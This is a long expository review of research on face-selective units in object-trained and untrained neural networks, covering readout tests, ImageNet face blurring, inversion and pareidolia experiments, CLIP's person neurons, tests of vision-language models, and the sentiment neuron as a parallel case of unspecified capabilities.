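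Research groups report different results on whether the preference carries over to new pictures. Baek and colleagues report that it does, but they changed only the faces. They did test their readout on new non-face pictures, but these still showed hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The other groups also changed the objects that faces were compared with, and the preference did not carry over. These results can both be true if the units respond to a feature that nearly all faces have and that is less common in hands and chairs than in the new objects.

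Different random weights are an unlikely explanation, since Baek and colleagues got similar results from a wide range of them. The architecture could be a factor, since Janini and Cichy tested only a ResNet-50. They also judged the candidate units by their average response, so they could have missed a few robust units among many fragile ones. The direct test would be to measure how the 250 or so units from one of Baek and colleagues' networks respond to the pictures that the other two groups used, but none of the three papers reports doing this.

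## Tests of whether these networks can tell people apart

Some units in both trained and untrained networks respond more to faces than to chairs, but that doesn't mean the network can tell one face from another. A good face detector responds the same way to every face. To recognise people, a network has to respond differently to different people's faces, yet similarly to different photographs of the same person.

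Here are the activations of two invented units for photographs of two people and a chair.

| | Anna | Ben | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Unit B | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Unit A has a face-selectivity index of 0.71, but it can't distinguish Anna from Ben. Unit B averages 3.5 for the two faces, the same as for the chair, so its index is 0 and a search for face-selective units would miss it. But if Unit B's activation is close to 5 for every photograph of Anna and close to 2 for every photograph of Ben, it distinguishes them perfectly. The number of face-selective units in a network is therefore a poor guide to whether the network can recognise people.

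### What a trained readout can show

Researchers usually test recognition by training a readout on labelled photographs of many people while the network stays frozen. In its simplest form, the readout is a single layer. For each person k, it computes

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the list of activations that the frozen network produces for a photograph, wₖ is a list of weights for that person and bₖ is a constant. The readout picks the person with the highest score. If Unit B were its only input, it could use B as the score for Anna and 7 − B as the score for Ben, because the first is larger whenever B is above 3.5.

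If a readout trained on labelled photographs can identify the same people in new photographs, the network's activations must contain information that distinguishes them. But the readout learned from the labels which activations correspond to each person, so the test doesn't show that the network could already recognise faces.

The readout's contribution depends partly on its size. The readout that Xu and colleagues trained on their face-deprived AlexNet had about 177 million weights in its first layer. VGG16 passes 4,096 activations to its last layer, so a single-layer readout that distinguishes 1,000 people needs only about 4 million weights. Success with the smaller readout is better evidence that the network's activations already largely separate one person's face from another's.

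A useful baseline is the same readout trained on a network with random weights. *Challenging the Classical View*, a study of how networks process identity and facial expression, reports that accuracy in untrained networks did not increase from layer to layer. Random layers therefore don't seem to make people easier to tell apart, although a readout may still distinguish them to some extent using information that survives from the original pixels.

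The same study found that networks trained to recognise facial expressions also came to represent identity, although their labels did not identify the people shown. However, these networks were trained only on pictures of faces.

A readout of this kind can only name people whose photographs it was trained on. Many real uses, such as checking a passport, require a system to decide whether two photographs it has never seen before show the same person. Researchers can test this without a readout by measuring how similar the network's activations are for the two photographs. Photographs of one person may share a hairstyle, lighting or background, and a network can score well on either test by picking up on these.

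### One network trained on both faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked why the brain has separate regions for faces. They trained some networks to recognise objects, some to recognise faces and some to do both. The networks trained only on objects performed poorly on face recognition, and vice versa.

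The networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for faces and objects, although the researchers had not assigned any part of the network to either task. This suggests that the two tasks need partly different features, since training would probably not have produced a second set if the features learned for objects worked just as well for recognising people.

These networks were trained to recognise faces, so it is unsurprising that they can. Their training left only the division unspecified. Dobs and colleagues found the same tendency to divide, to varying degrees, for other visual categories.

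In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, Khosla and Wehbe report that features from a network trained to predict responses in the fusiform face area were better for identifying faces than features from networks trained to predict responses in other brain regions. They were also better than features from a network trained on a visual task.

### Naming a thousand people

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* that networks trained only on objects can support sophisticated face processing, including recognising individuals. They used five networks (VGG11, VGG13, VGG16, ResNet101 and DenseNet169) and trained only the last layer of each on faces. Their conclusion seems to contradict that of Dobs and colleagues.

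The third experiment tested how well the last layer could identify 1,000 people from a collection of celebrity photographs. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Earlier training | Average accuracy | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34% | DenseNet169, 45% | VGG16, 26% |
| Caltech-256, without people | 20% | ResNet101, 33% | DenseNet169, 7% |

Caltech-256 is a much smaller collection of pictures in 256 categories. Eight research assistants identified 12 categories of people. The researchers removed these, along with pictures in other categories that showed people. They also made a second version without animals by removing 48 more categories. Accuracy was similar with and without the animals, so the figures in the table cover both versions.

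The face-deprived AlexNet had seen animal faces, but these don't appear to be necessary for a readout to tell people apart. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, networks that had seen neither people nor animals did about as well as those that had seen animals.

Zhao and colleagues and Dobs and colleagues can both be right, because they judge success differently. An accuracy of 34% is 340 times better than guessing, but the readout still named the wrong person in about two photographs out of three. Dobs and colleagues compared object-trained networks with networks trained for face recognition, a much higher standard than guessing. Zhao and colleagues did not train their readout on a face-trained network or on one with random weights, so it is hard to say where their networks' performance falls between the two.

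Researchers disagree about when a network can be said to process faces. Zhao and colleagues object to studies that measure how an object-trained network responds to faces without first training it to do anything with them. They compare this to playing sounds while recording from a neuron in the visual cortex and treating any activity as evidence of hearing. They are right that a response alone doesn't show that a network can do a task. But a readout trained on faces may itself supply part of the ability that researchers want to find in the network.

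### Whether ImageNet's faces were blurred

Zhao and colleagues say their ImageNet networks had never seen a human face. They used ready-made weights from PyTorch, a software library, and cite a notice on the ImageNet website, dated 11 March 2021, as evidence that all the faces in the collection had been blurred.

PyTorch was distributing networks trained on ImageNet before then. Xu and colleagues used the ordinary AlexNet from PyTorch 1.2.0, released in 2019, as their example of a network that had seen faces. Zhao and colleagues' five networks had probably learned from the original photographs, about one in six of which shows a face. A notice about the photographs isn't evidence that anyone retrained those networks on the blurred versions.

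The 34% accuracy is therefore best read as a result for networks that had seen many unlabelled faces. The 20% from Caltech-256 is better evidence of what a network can do without seeing faces, because the researchers removed people from that dataset.

The ImageNet networks may also have done better partly because they were exposed to faces. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's greater variety, which is plausible. The readout on the face-deprived AlexNet told people apart at least as well as the readout on the ordinary network, so removing faces from a large image collection does not seem to do much harm by itself.

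### Upside-down faces

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the last layer of each network to sort pictures into faces and objects, using 12,880 pictures of faces and 12,658 of objects. All five ImageNet networks classified more than 97% of new pictures correctly. When the researchers turned 300 other face pictures upside down, the networks became 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate at classifying them as faces. Turning objects upside down did not reduce accuracy. The researchers see this as a sign of human-like face processing.

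This is weak evidence that the networks process faces as people do. The human effect is about recognising people, but the networks were tested only on whether a picture showed a face. Nearly all the faces used to train the readout were presumably upright, so the readout itself may have learned to detect upright faces better than inverted ones.

The comparison with objects is also unfair. An upside-down car is still not a face, so a network can keep classifying it as an object even if it can no longer recognise it as a car. Two of the five networks were slightly better at classifying objects when they were upside down, by 3.1 and 3.8 points. Six of the ten categories of test objects are animals, and an upside-down cat or monkey may look less like a human face than an upright one.

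*The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a harder test, in which a VGG-16 trained on objects had to recognise both objects and faces. Accuracy fell for both when the pictures were upside down, and the drop for faces was not significantly different from the drop for objects (p = 0.32). Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, likewise summarise earlier research as showing that networks trained to identify faces have the human inversion effect, while those trained on general object categories do not.

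When Zhao and colleagues repeated their test with the Caltech-256 networks, all the architectures except DenseNet169 again classified fewer upside-down faces as faces. They suggest that DenseNet169's more sophisticated design may process images differently. But the same design showed the effect with ImageNet weights, and its Caltech-256 version was also the worst at naming people. A simpler explanation is that it learned poor features from the smaller collection.

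They also looked for face units among the activations entering the last layer. In the ImageNet networks, the activations of between 10% and 20% of these units correlated with correct answers for faces. Everything before the last layer was frozen, so any real face units should have existed before that layer was trained. The paper instead describes them as having developed while the layer learned to sort faces from objects. About 5% of unrelated units would pass the test by chance, since the threshold was p < 0.05 and the paper mentions no correction for the number of units tested.

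### Illusory faces

Several researchers have also tested networks on pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. These tests measure face detection, but their results also depend on whether a network has learned to tell people apart.

Zhao and colleagues collected 300 pictures of illusory faces from Flickr and recorded how often their networks classified the pictures as faces. The ranges below cover the five architectures.

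| Earlier training | Illusory faces classified as faces | Ordinary objects classified as faces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13–20% | 5–7% | 7–14 points |
| Caltech-256, without people | 24–47% | 11–38% | 6–13 points |
| Caltech-256, without people or animals | 29–52% | 24–41% | 2–11 points |

The networks were more likely to classify illusory faces as faces than they were to classify ordinary objects as faces, but the difference was not significant for two of the five networks trained without images of people or animals. They classified most illusory faces as objects. In VGG16 with ImageNet weights, the average activations for illusory faces were much closer to those for objects (a distance of 7.9) than to those for real faces (17.6).

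The high false-alarm rates in the Caltech-256 networks suggest a problem with the readouts. The readouts did well on new pictures from the collections used to train them, but classified between 11% and 41% of ordinary objects from another collection as faces. The training faces came from a collection of mostly public event photographs, often with many people in them, while the training objects came from Caltech-256. A readout could partly separate the two by detecting crowds and cluttered backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues argue that they ruled out irrelevant differences between the collections by resizing the pictures and standardising their colour values, but neither step removes crowds from the pictures.

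Gupta and Dobs asked what kind of training makes a network respond to illusory faces as people do. They trained five VGG16-based networks on different combinations of object and face tasks, then compared the networks' activations with magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people. The test pictures showed 32 real faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 similar objects without a face. In people, the response to illusory faces was most like the response to real faces 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and most like the response to objects at 255 milliseconds.

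The network trained only on object categories represented illusory faces much like real ones until its last few layers, though Gupta and Dobs note that many of its training images contained faces. The network trained only to identify people hardly treated illusory faces as faces, and from its middle layers onwards it strongly separated real faces from everything else. Training on objects thus seems to make a network treat a broader range of images as faces than training on identity does.

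The researchers then covered parts of each illusory face to find out which pixels led a network to classify it as a face. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and areas that contributed more have higher scores.

| Network trained on | Eyes, for "face" | Eyes, for "object" | Mouth, for "face" | Mouth, for "object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories only | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Face identity only | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

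A network trained on both face identity and object categories scored 0.72 for the eyes and 0.67 for the mouth when classifying pictures as faces, and much lower when classifying them as objects. Of the five networks, only this one clearly relied on the eyes, which matter most to people. An object-trained network that responds to an illusory face may therefore not be using the same features as a person. The experiment used one network for each kind of training and only 32 illusory faces, so some of the smaller differences might not appear in newly trained networks.

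### Person neurons in CLIP

Researchers need labelled photographs of people before they can use an object-trained network to identify anyone by name. CLIP is different because many of the captions it learned from name the people shown.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes units in CLIP that respond to particular people, including Donald Trump, Lady Gaga and Hitler. According to the paper, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first such unit, for Spider-Man, by looking at the images that activated it most. The team studied other units using the images that activated them most, synthesised pictures, and English words shown to the network as images. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several distinct things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%.

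CLIP's Spider-Man unit responds to photographs of the character in costume, comic-book drawings and the written word "spider". OpenAI's announcement of the research, *multimodal neurons*, compares it to a human neuron that responds to the actress Halle Berry. The unit shows that CLIP links different signs of the same character, but it doesn't show that CLIP can recognise a face, because Spider-Man wears a mask.

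To test the Trump unit more directly, the researchers collected photographs of 11 public figures speaking at a microphone, keeping only those that clearly showed the person's face. The unit responded most to Trump. Because the photographs all showed similar scenes, the setting probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The unit may still rely on more than the face. It also responds to "Make America Great Again" hats and to the words "The Wall", and a photograph of a speech can include flags, slogans and familiar clothes. The researchers think of such units as something like visual versions of a topic, which is probably a better description than "face recogniser". Testing the unit on the same photographs cropped to the face would show how much the face contributes.

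Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units rather than a dedicated unit for each. The Trump unit, for example, also helps to represent Mike Pence, his former vice-president. The lack of a dedicated unit is therefore not evidence that CLIP cannot recognise someone.

### Names in captions

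The people who designed CLIP's training did not give it a list of people to recognise, but the captions did much of the same work. In simplified form, the training program takes a batch of images and captions, scores how well each image matches each caption, and calculates

probability of the right caption = e^(score of right caption) / sum of e^(score) over all captions

It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is −log of that probability.

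Suppose a batch contains photographs of two politicians at microphones, with captions that differ only in the name. If the network can't tell the politicians apart, it gives both captions the same score, so the probability of the right caption is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If recognising the person raises the right caption's score by 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. Training therefore rewards the network for recognising people whenever names help to match images with captions.

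*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives a similar explanation without the calculation. It points out that photographs of politicians speaking are very common online and hard to caption without knowing who the politicians are. Which people get their own unit depends partly on chance, but also seems to depend on how often they appear and how strongly people react to them. The captions date from 2019, and the researchers think captions from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit as well.

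Captions identify people less reliably than the labels in a face-recognition dataset, because a name may be missing, wrong or refer to someone else in the picture. But they still provide some information about who is shown. CLIP's developers may not have intended it to recognise public figures, but its training data included their names, so this ability is not a good example of an unspecified capability.

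Captions also make the network's ability to recognise people much easier to use. A user can type a description that includes a name instead of training a readout on labelled photographs. CLIP's text network then converts the description into a list of numbers to compare with the image. This removes the main weakness of the readout test, because the tester adds no labelled faces. But CLIP can do this only because its training already included names.

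Text in the picture can make such a test misleading. In one example from the paper, CLIP gave "iPod" a 95.5% probability for a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it several times. A name on a badge or banner could similarly lead CLIP to name a person correctly without recognising their face.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models generate text about images, so a user can ask one whether a picture shows a face. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) show in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* why the answer may not be good evidence of what the model has detected. They asked models to classify each face-like region in photographs of illusory faces as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other.

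For each of 400 regions that people had judged not to look human, the researchers made three control pictures: a crop from the background of the same photograph, the face-like region cut into tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. If a model answers "human" because it detects the arrangement of a face, it should do so less often for the controls. The table shows how often each model answered "human" when the researchers described the categories as kinds of face.

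| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL answered "human" for a similar share of the face-like regions, but only LLaVA-1.5 was clearly responding to the arrangement. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" for every plain patch, and it described a person in each of the 20 patches it was asked to describe. It classified every real face as human too, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only real faces.

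The wording of the prompts also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only the category names, it answered "human" for 11.0% of the face-like regions and 16.8% of the backgrounds. When they told it that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened the human category to include such patterns, it answered "human" for 96.2% of the regions and at least 99.5% of each kind of control. By contrast, when given four descriptions for each category, including textures and other things that are not faces, both CLIP models chose "human" more often for the face-like regions than for any of the controls.

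These are small or fairly old models, so the error rates may not apply to the most capable models of 2026. Tests of newer models still need controls, including tests of whether they can tell who is in a photograph. A fair test of whether a chatbot can identify someone from their face would remove any writing, cover the face in some copies and include other people in similar clothes and settings. If the chatbot still gave the same name with the face covered, it would have to be using something other than the face.

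A model's refusal to name someone is also hard to interpret, because a developer can train the model to decline without removing the information it would need to answer. Researchers with access to the model's activations could check for that information with a readout, or with pairs of photographs of people the readout was never trained on.

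## Why face units form and what they imply about unspecified capabilities

Face units appear in networks trained to name objects, classify scenes, rebuild video frames or match altered copies of a photograph, although face recognition is not part of any of these tasks. There are four possible explanations. A face may help to predict the label. Faces may be common enough to be worth encoding. A network that has to tell photographs apart may need face features. Or faces may look so alike that almost any set of features separates them from other things. More than one explanation can be true, but each implies different conditions under which face units should appear.

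### A face as a clue to the label

Yosinski and colleagues thought their AlexNet had learned to detect faces because a face is partial information about the label. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose 60% of bow-tie photographs show a face and 15% of all other photographs do. Then

odds of "bow tie" after seeing a face = odds before × (0.60 / 0.15) = odds before × 4

If there is no face, the odds fall by about half (0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47). How much a face helps depends on how clearly the rest of the picture already indicates the correct label. The training loss in this table is for a bow-tie photograph that shows a face, and it equals −log of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

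| Probability of "bow tie" without the face | Probability with the face | Training loss without | Training loss with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no other clue) | 0.4% | 6.91 | 5.52 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The invented numbers are close to the real ones for clothing as a whole. Yang and colleagues found a face in 58.9% of the photographs in ImageNet's 49 clothing categories, and their counts imply a rate of 15.1% for all the other photographs. A face therefore multiplies the odds that a photograph is in one of the clothing categories by 3.9. It helps much less in deciding which one, since people also wear ties and hats.

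The ablation results fit this explanation, because switching off face units lowered accuracy on categories such as "seat belt" and "cradle". The 2015 survey of a scene network fits it too, because the number of channels for an object depended more on how well the object predicted a scene than on how often it appeared. But labels can't be the whole explanation, since networks trained without any labels also have face units.

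### Why blurring faces costs so little accuracy

Blurring every face reduced the accuracy of the 15 networks trained by Yang and colleagues by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and AlexNet's by 0.2. The drop should have been larger if faces were very useful clues.

Part of the reason is that faces are rare in most categories. Only 216 of the 1,000 have a face in more than a quarter of their photographs. Even in those 216, the face is usually one clue among several. In the last row of the table above, removing the face changes the probability by less than one percentage point, and "bow tie" stays the top answer. The face affects accuracy only when the other clues give the top categories similar probabilities.

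A blurred face also still shows that a person is there, which is all the bow-tie calculation needs. Yang and colleagues trained some of their networks further to draw boxes around objects, including people. Networks first trained on the original photographs scored 84.4 at finding people, and those first trained on the blurred ones scored 84.8.

Top-five accuracy fell more in categories where the blur covered more of the image, by 0.3 points where it covered less than 1% and by 4.0 points where it covered at least 8%. But as with the masks, a large blur is also more likely to hide the labelled object.

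The small drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that networks don't need facial detail to name objects, but they may still use faces as a sign of a person. A better test of whether they do would be to remove the whole person from the picture, or to train a network on clear faces and blur them only at test time, so that it can't learn to do without them.

### Common structure and limited room

The 2012 YouTube network was trained without labels to reconstruct frames with as little activity as possible. A feature helps with that if it captures a common pattern. The neurons that best detected faces, bodies and cats fit this explanation, as does the drop in accuracy when the researchers removed frames with faces from the training data.

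Frequency alone doesn't say which patterns get a unit, though. Walls and sky are more common than faces in most collections. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, offer a theory that adds what frequency leaves out. They start from superposition, in which features outnumber units and not every feature can have a unit to itself. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one lowers the training loss, which depends on how predictive it is as well as how common. They assume that

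importance of the feature ranked r ∝ r^(−β), with β greater than 1

With β = 2, for example, the top feature is 100 times as important as the tenth. The most important features have units mostly to themselves, while the rest share units in ways that differ between networks.

If this is right, units with a single clear meaning should recur in networks trained separately. To find such recurring units, Dravid and colleagues ran the same images through two models and kept each pair of units whose activations were each other's closest match. In vision models with between 80 million and 5 billion weights, the number of matched pairs grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many units would have three to five times as many recurring ones. The recurring units also became more selective as the models grew, while the others stayed less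 selective.

A face feature is a good candidate for a high rank, since faces are common in photographs and provide a lot of information about the rest of the image. This would explain why researchers keep finding face units in networks with different designs and tasks. But a network with no face unit also fits the theory if we assume that the face feature ranks lower there. Testing the theory would require measuring how much a face feature lowers the loss before checking whether it has its own unit.

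### Telling photographs apart

Prince and colleagues argue that face units form because a network is trained to represent each photograph differently from all the others. This training doesn't favour any category, but the units in a layer must together cover the whole range of training images, so some come to respond to the part of that range where faces lie. On their account, some units respond to faces because faces have especially distinctive visual properties among natural images.

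The account also covers label-trained networks, because sorting photographs into 1,000 categories requires telling many pictures apart. It also implies that the units depend on the training images. The researchers' network developed very few body units, and they suspect this is because ImageNet doesn't show enough variety of poses and social situations.

The need to tell photographs apart doesn't by itself explain why a unit would treat faces as a group, because a unit that responds equally to every face helps separate faces from other pictures but not one portrait from another. The explanation also fits the 2012 network less well, because that network's objective never compared one frame with another. Rebuilding a frame does require keeping what makes it different, but this is a weaker requirement than telling frames apart.

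Prince and colleagues suggest testing their account by changing only the images and keeping the architecture and objective fixed. They mention footage from cameras worn by infants and image collections with every face blurred.

### Faces as an easy category

Faces are also easier to pick out than most things because they look so much alike. In untrained networks, categories whose pictures clustered tightly, including faces, tended to have more selective units. Of the four explanations, only this one applies before training.

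This explanation accounts for a weak preference much better than a strong one. Prince and colleagues' localizer classified 14.6% of the units in the first fully connected layer of an untrained AlexNet as selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The average t value was 6.6 before training and 13.4 after. The untrained units' preferences also failed to carry over to a second set of pictures, and the other two groups that tested this found the same.

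Dravid and colleagues searched for matching units in pairs of untrained models and found very few. Larger models did not have systematically more. Two random networks may each have units that pass a test for faces, but those units probably respond to different things. Training seems to make the features of separate networks more similar.

| Observation | Clue to the label | Common structure | Telling photographs apart | Faces look alike |
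|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face units in label-trained networks | Explains | Explains | Explains | Explains a weak preference |
| Face units without labels | Does not explain | Explains | Explains for networks trained to tell images apart | Explains a weak preference |
| Weakly selective units before training | Does not explain | Does not explain | Does not explain | Explains |
| Less selective units after training without faces | Explains | Explains | Explains | Does not explain |

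The explanations fit together reasonably well if faces are easy to represent because they look alike, and training then sharpens the representation whenever doing so reduces the loss. This can happen when a network is trained to predict labels, rebuild frames or tell photographs apart. It is harder to say how much each explanation contributes in a given network, because faces are common, predictive, distinctive and uniform. A category with only one of these properties would be more informative. Toilets come close, since random networks have many units for them and they are much rarer than faces in ordinary photographs.

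### From a face unit to a capability

Face units are often used as an example of a network acquiring a capability that nobody specified. The argument needs five steps, and each requires its own evidence:

1. **The information is present.** The network's activations differ between faces and other things. Even untrained networks meet this condition, so it says little about what training produced.
2. **A unit is selective.** At least one unit responds reliably more to faces, including on new pictures with new non-faces. Several groups have shown this for trained networks. For untrained networks it is disputed.
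3. **The network uses the unit.** Switching it off changes what the network does. The closest evidence is the ablation by Prince and colleagues, where later layers responded less to faces and recognition of some categories collapsed. But the categories came from a readout that the researchers had added.
4. **A simple readout can exploit it.** A small classifier trained on the frozen activations can detect faces. Several studies have shown this, and the readouts can also name people, though with many more errors.
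5. **A user can call on it.** Someone can get an answer about faces without first training anything. An ImageNet classifier has no output for "face", so this step fails for most of the networks in which face units are a surprise.

No step guarantees the next. A readout can succeed by combining many weakly informative units, even if none of them is selective. A unit can also be selective without being used, like the toilet-selective units in a random network, which has no task to use them for.

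There is good evidence for the fifth step only in models whose training included language. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues made one such model report faces by raising the activity of its face units. Even in these models, a face unit doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier work tested whether internal units or detectors respond to faces. They instead tested whether a model's answer in words depends on a face being present, and found that for some models it did not.

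Face detection therefore reaches the fourth step in networks trained without face labels, and so does telling people apart if modest accuracy is enough. The fourth step may be the one that matters when assessing a released network, because anyone with the weights and some labelled photographs can add the missing readout with little effort.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known parallel to a face unit comes from text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next letter. They then froze the network and trained a linear readout to classify reviews as positive or negative. A penalty on the readout's weights pushed it to use few units, and the readout relied mostly on one unit.

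A threshold on that single unit classified film reviews correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a readout that used all 4,096 units.

The researchers also had the network write text while they held the unit at a fixed value. It wrote positive reviews at +1 and negative ones at −1. The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. This experiment covers the third step above and part of the fifth, since a user can set the tone of the text by changing one number, without further training. No experiment on a face unit in an object classifier covers as much.

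Radford and colleagues say it is an open question why the network represented sentiment so cleanly. They suggest that sentiment helps to predict the next letter, and this is the same idea as a face helping to predict "bow tie". For example, after the letters "terri", a reviewer who has complained for three sentences is more likely to be writing "terrible" than "terrific". They also suggest that the network's design may play a part. It multiplies each unit by its own control signal, which may make the network more likely to keep a feature in a single unit.

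They concluded that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested that conclusion in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training a new readout on all the other units.

| Units given to the readout | Accuracy on film-review sentences | Accuracy on full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 91.8% |
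| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 91.5% |

Removing the unit made almost no difference. In a further test on the film-review sentences, 100 random units usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. So the unit was nearly sufficient for the task but not necessary, and the claim that it held almost all the information was wrong. The original neuron was not a fluke, though, because Donnelly and Roegiest found a sentiment neuron with positive and negative values swapped when they retrained the network.

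This doesn't contradict the experiment in which the unit steered the text. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new readout after each removal, which shows what the other units could supply, whereas holding the unit at a fixed value shows how the network uses it. The two groups that switched off face units in image networks reached different conclusions for much the same reason.

Another weakness of the readout is that it usually takes the units' values after the last letter, and these depend heavily on the most recent words. Ordinary test data did not reveal this, but when Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every film-review sentence, accuracy with all 4,096 units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Averaging the values over the whole sentence gave 89.1% on the altered text. Face readouts trained on one photograph collection could likewise score well on a standard test while depending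 on something superficial.

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, across a range of more recent language models, a single direction, or combination of units, captures most of the difference between positive and negative text, and that changing it affects the models' behaviour. This suggests that clean representations of sentiment are common but need not be confined to one unit.

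### Who has drawn the inference

The general conclusion appears in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which says that its researchers were very surprised by the result and believe it reflects "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict what comes next. It also suggests that predicting the next frame of a video might produce useful representations of objects, scenes and actions, but it calls the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear".

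*Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) goes further and takes the sentiment neuron as evidence that such systems can learn for themselves which aspects of an unstructured environment are significant. That is a lot to infer from one unit. The researchers who found the unit chose product reviews because they wanted good representations of sentiment, and they found it with a readout trained on sentiment labels.

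Researchers who study face units have mostly claimed less. Prince and colleagues conclude that face-selective tuning can form without any objective that refers to categories, and their data support this well. This claim concerns the second step, and their ablations are evidence for the third.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that these capabilities are unsurprising because the training data contained many examples of what the networks learned to detect. About one in six ImageNet photographs shows a face, and product reviews consist largely of people saying whether they liked something. Radford and colleagues make a similar point when they say it would be unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

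ImageNet's photographs include faces, so the capability didn't come from nowhere. It was still unspecified, because that term refers to the labels and the objective, not to the content of the images. Developers couldn't necessarily have predicted it either, since they would have needed to know what was in the data, and Yang and colleagues didn't publish their count of ImageNet's faces until ten years after AlexNet. Auditing a training set is therefore one way to anticipate what a network might learn.

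Another objection is that researchers find only the concepts they test for. Le and colleagues looked for faces, bodies and cats, and found neurons for all three. Among thousands of units, at least one will match almost any category to some degree. The dog-face channel that also responded to a flowered blanket shows how easily an expected label can hide a unit's other responses.

This objection weakens claims that faces are special or that a unit means only "face", but not the claim that networks learn things nobody specified, since it implies that there are more of these than anyone has listed. Some methods also start from the network instead of a list of concepts. AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped videos by how similarly their model represented them, then looked for clusters of units that responded most strongly to each group. They found clusters for animals and for natural landscapes that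 they believed nobody had described in the human brain, and brain recordings from people watching films confirmed both. People still had to name the groups, but they didn't have to think of them beforehand.

A third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that a selective unit is not a capability. For example, removing the sentiment neuron hardly affected the readout.

The best reply is to accept the objection and say which of the five steps the evidence reaches. If switching the units off changes the output, or raising their activity makes the model label an image as a face, the evidence shows much more than selectivity. The evidence so far gives much stronger support to the claim that object-trained networks contain features from which a face detector is easy to build than to the claim that they can detect faces.

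### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call face units emergent, meaning that neither the labels nor the objective specified them. Language model researchers usually use the word differently. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

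Something can be emergent in either sense without the other. Face units are unspecified, but nothing suggests that they need a large network. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, which is small by current standards. A simpler method than the one used for the 2012 network also found face features in YouTube pictures.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰.

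| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. This argument doesn't affect whether a face unit is unspecified, because that depends on what the network was trained to do, not on how a score changes with size. Thresholds for face selectivity have a similar problem, since a strict cut-off can make a gradual difference between networks look like the difference between having face units and having none.

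The 2026 results from Dravid and colleagues are relevant to both meanings. The recurring units formed in models with quite different training objectives, none of which specified the units' features. The number of these units also grew smoothly with model size. But individual features could still get their own unit abruptly at a particular size, even if the total grows smoothly. Researchers could test whether this happens with face units by running one localizer on a series of networks that differ only in size, and reporting how selective the units are as well as how many pass.

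OpenAI's statement about "certain large neural networks" conflates the two meanings. The sentiment neuron is good evidence that a feature can form without anyone specifying it. But Radford and colleagues reported it in a network of only one size, so their result doesn't show that the network had to be large.
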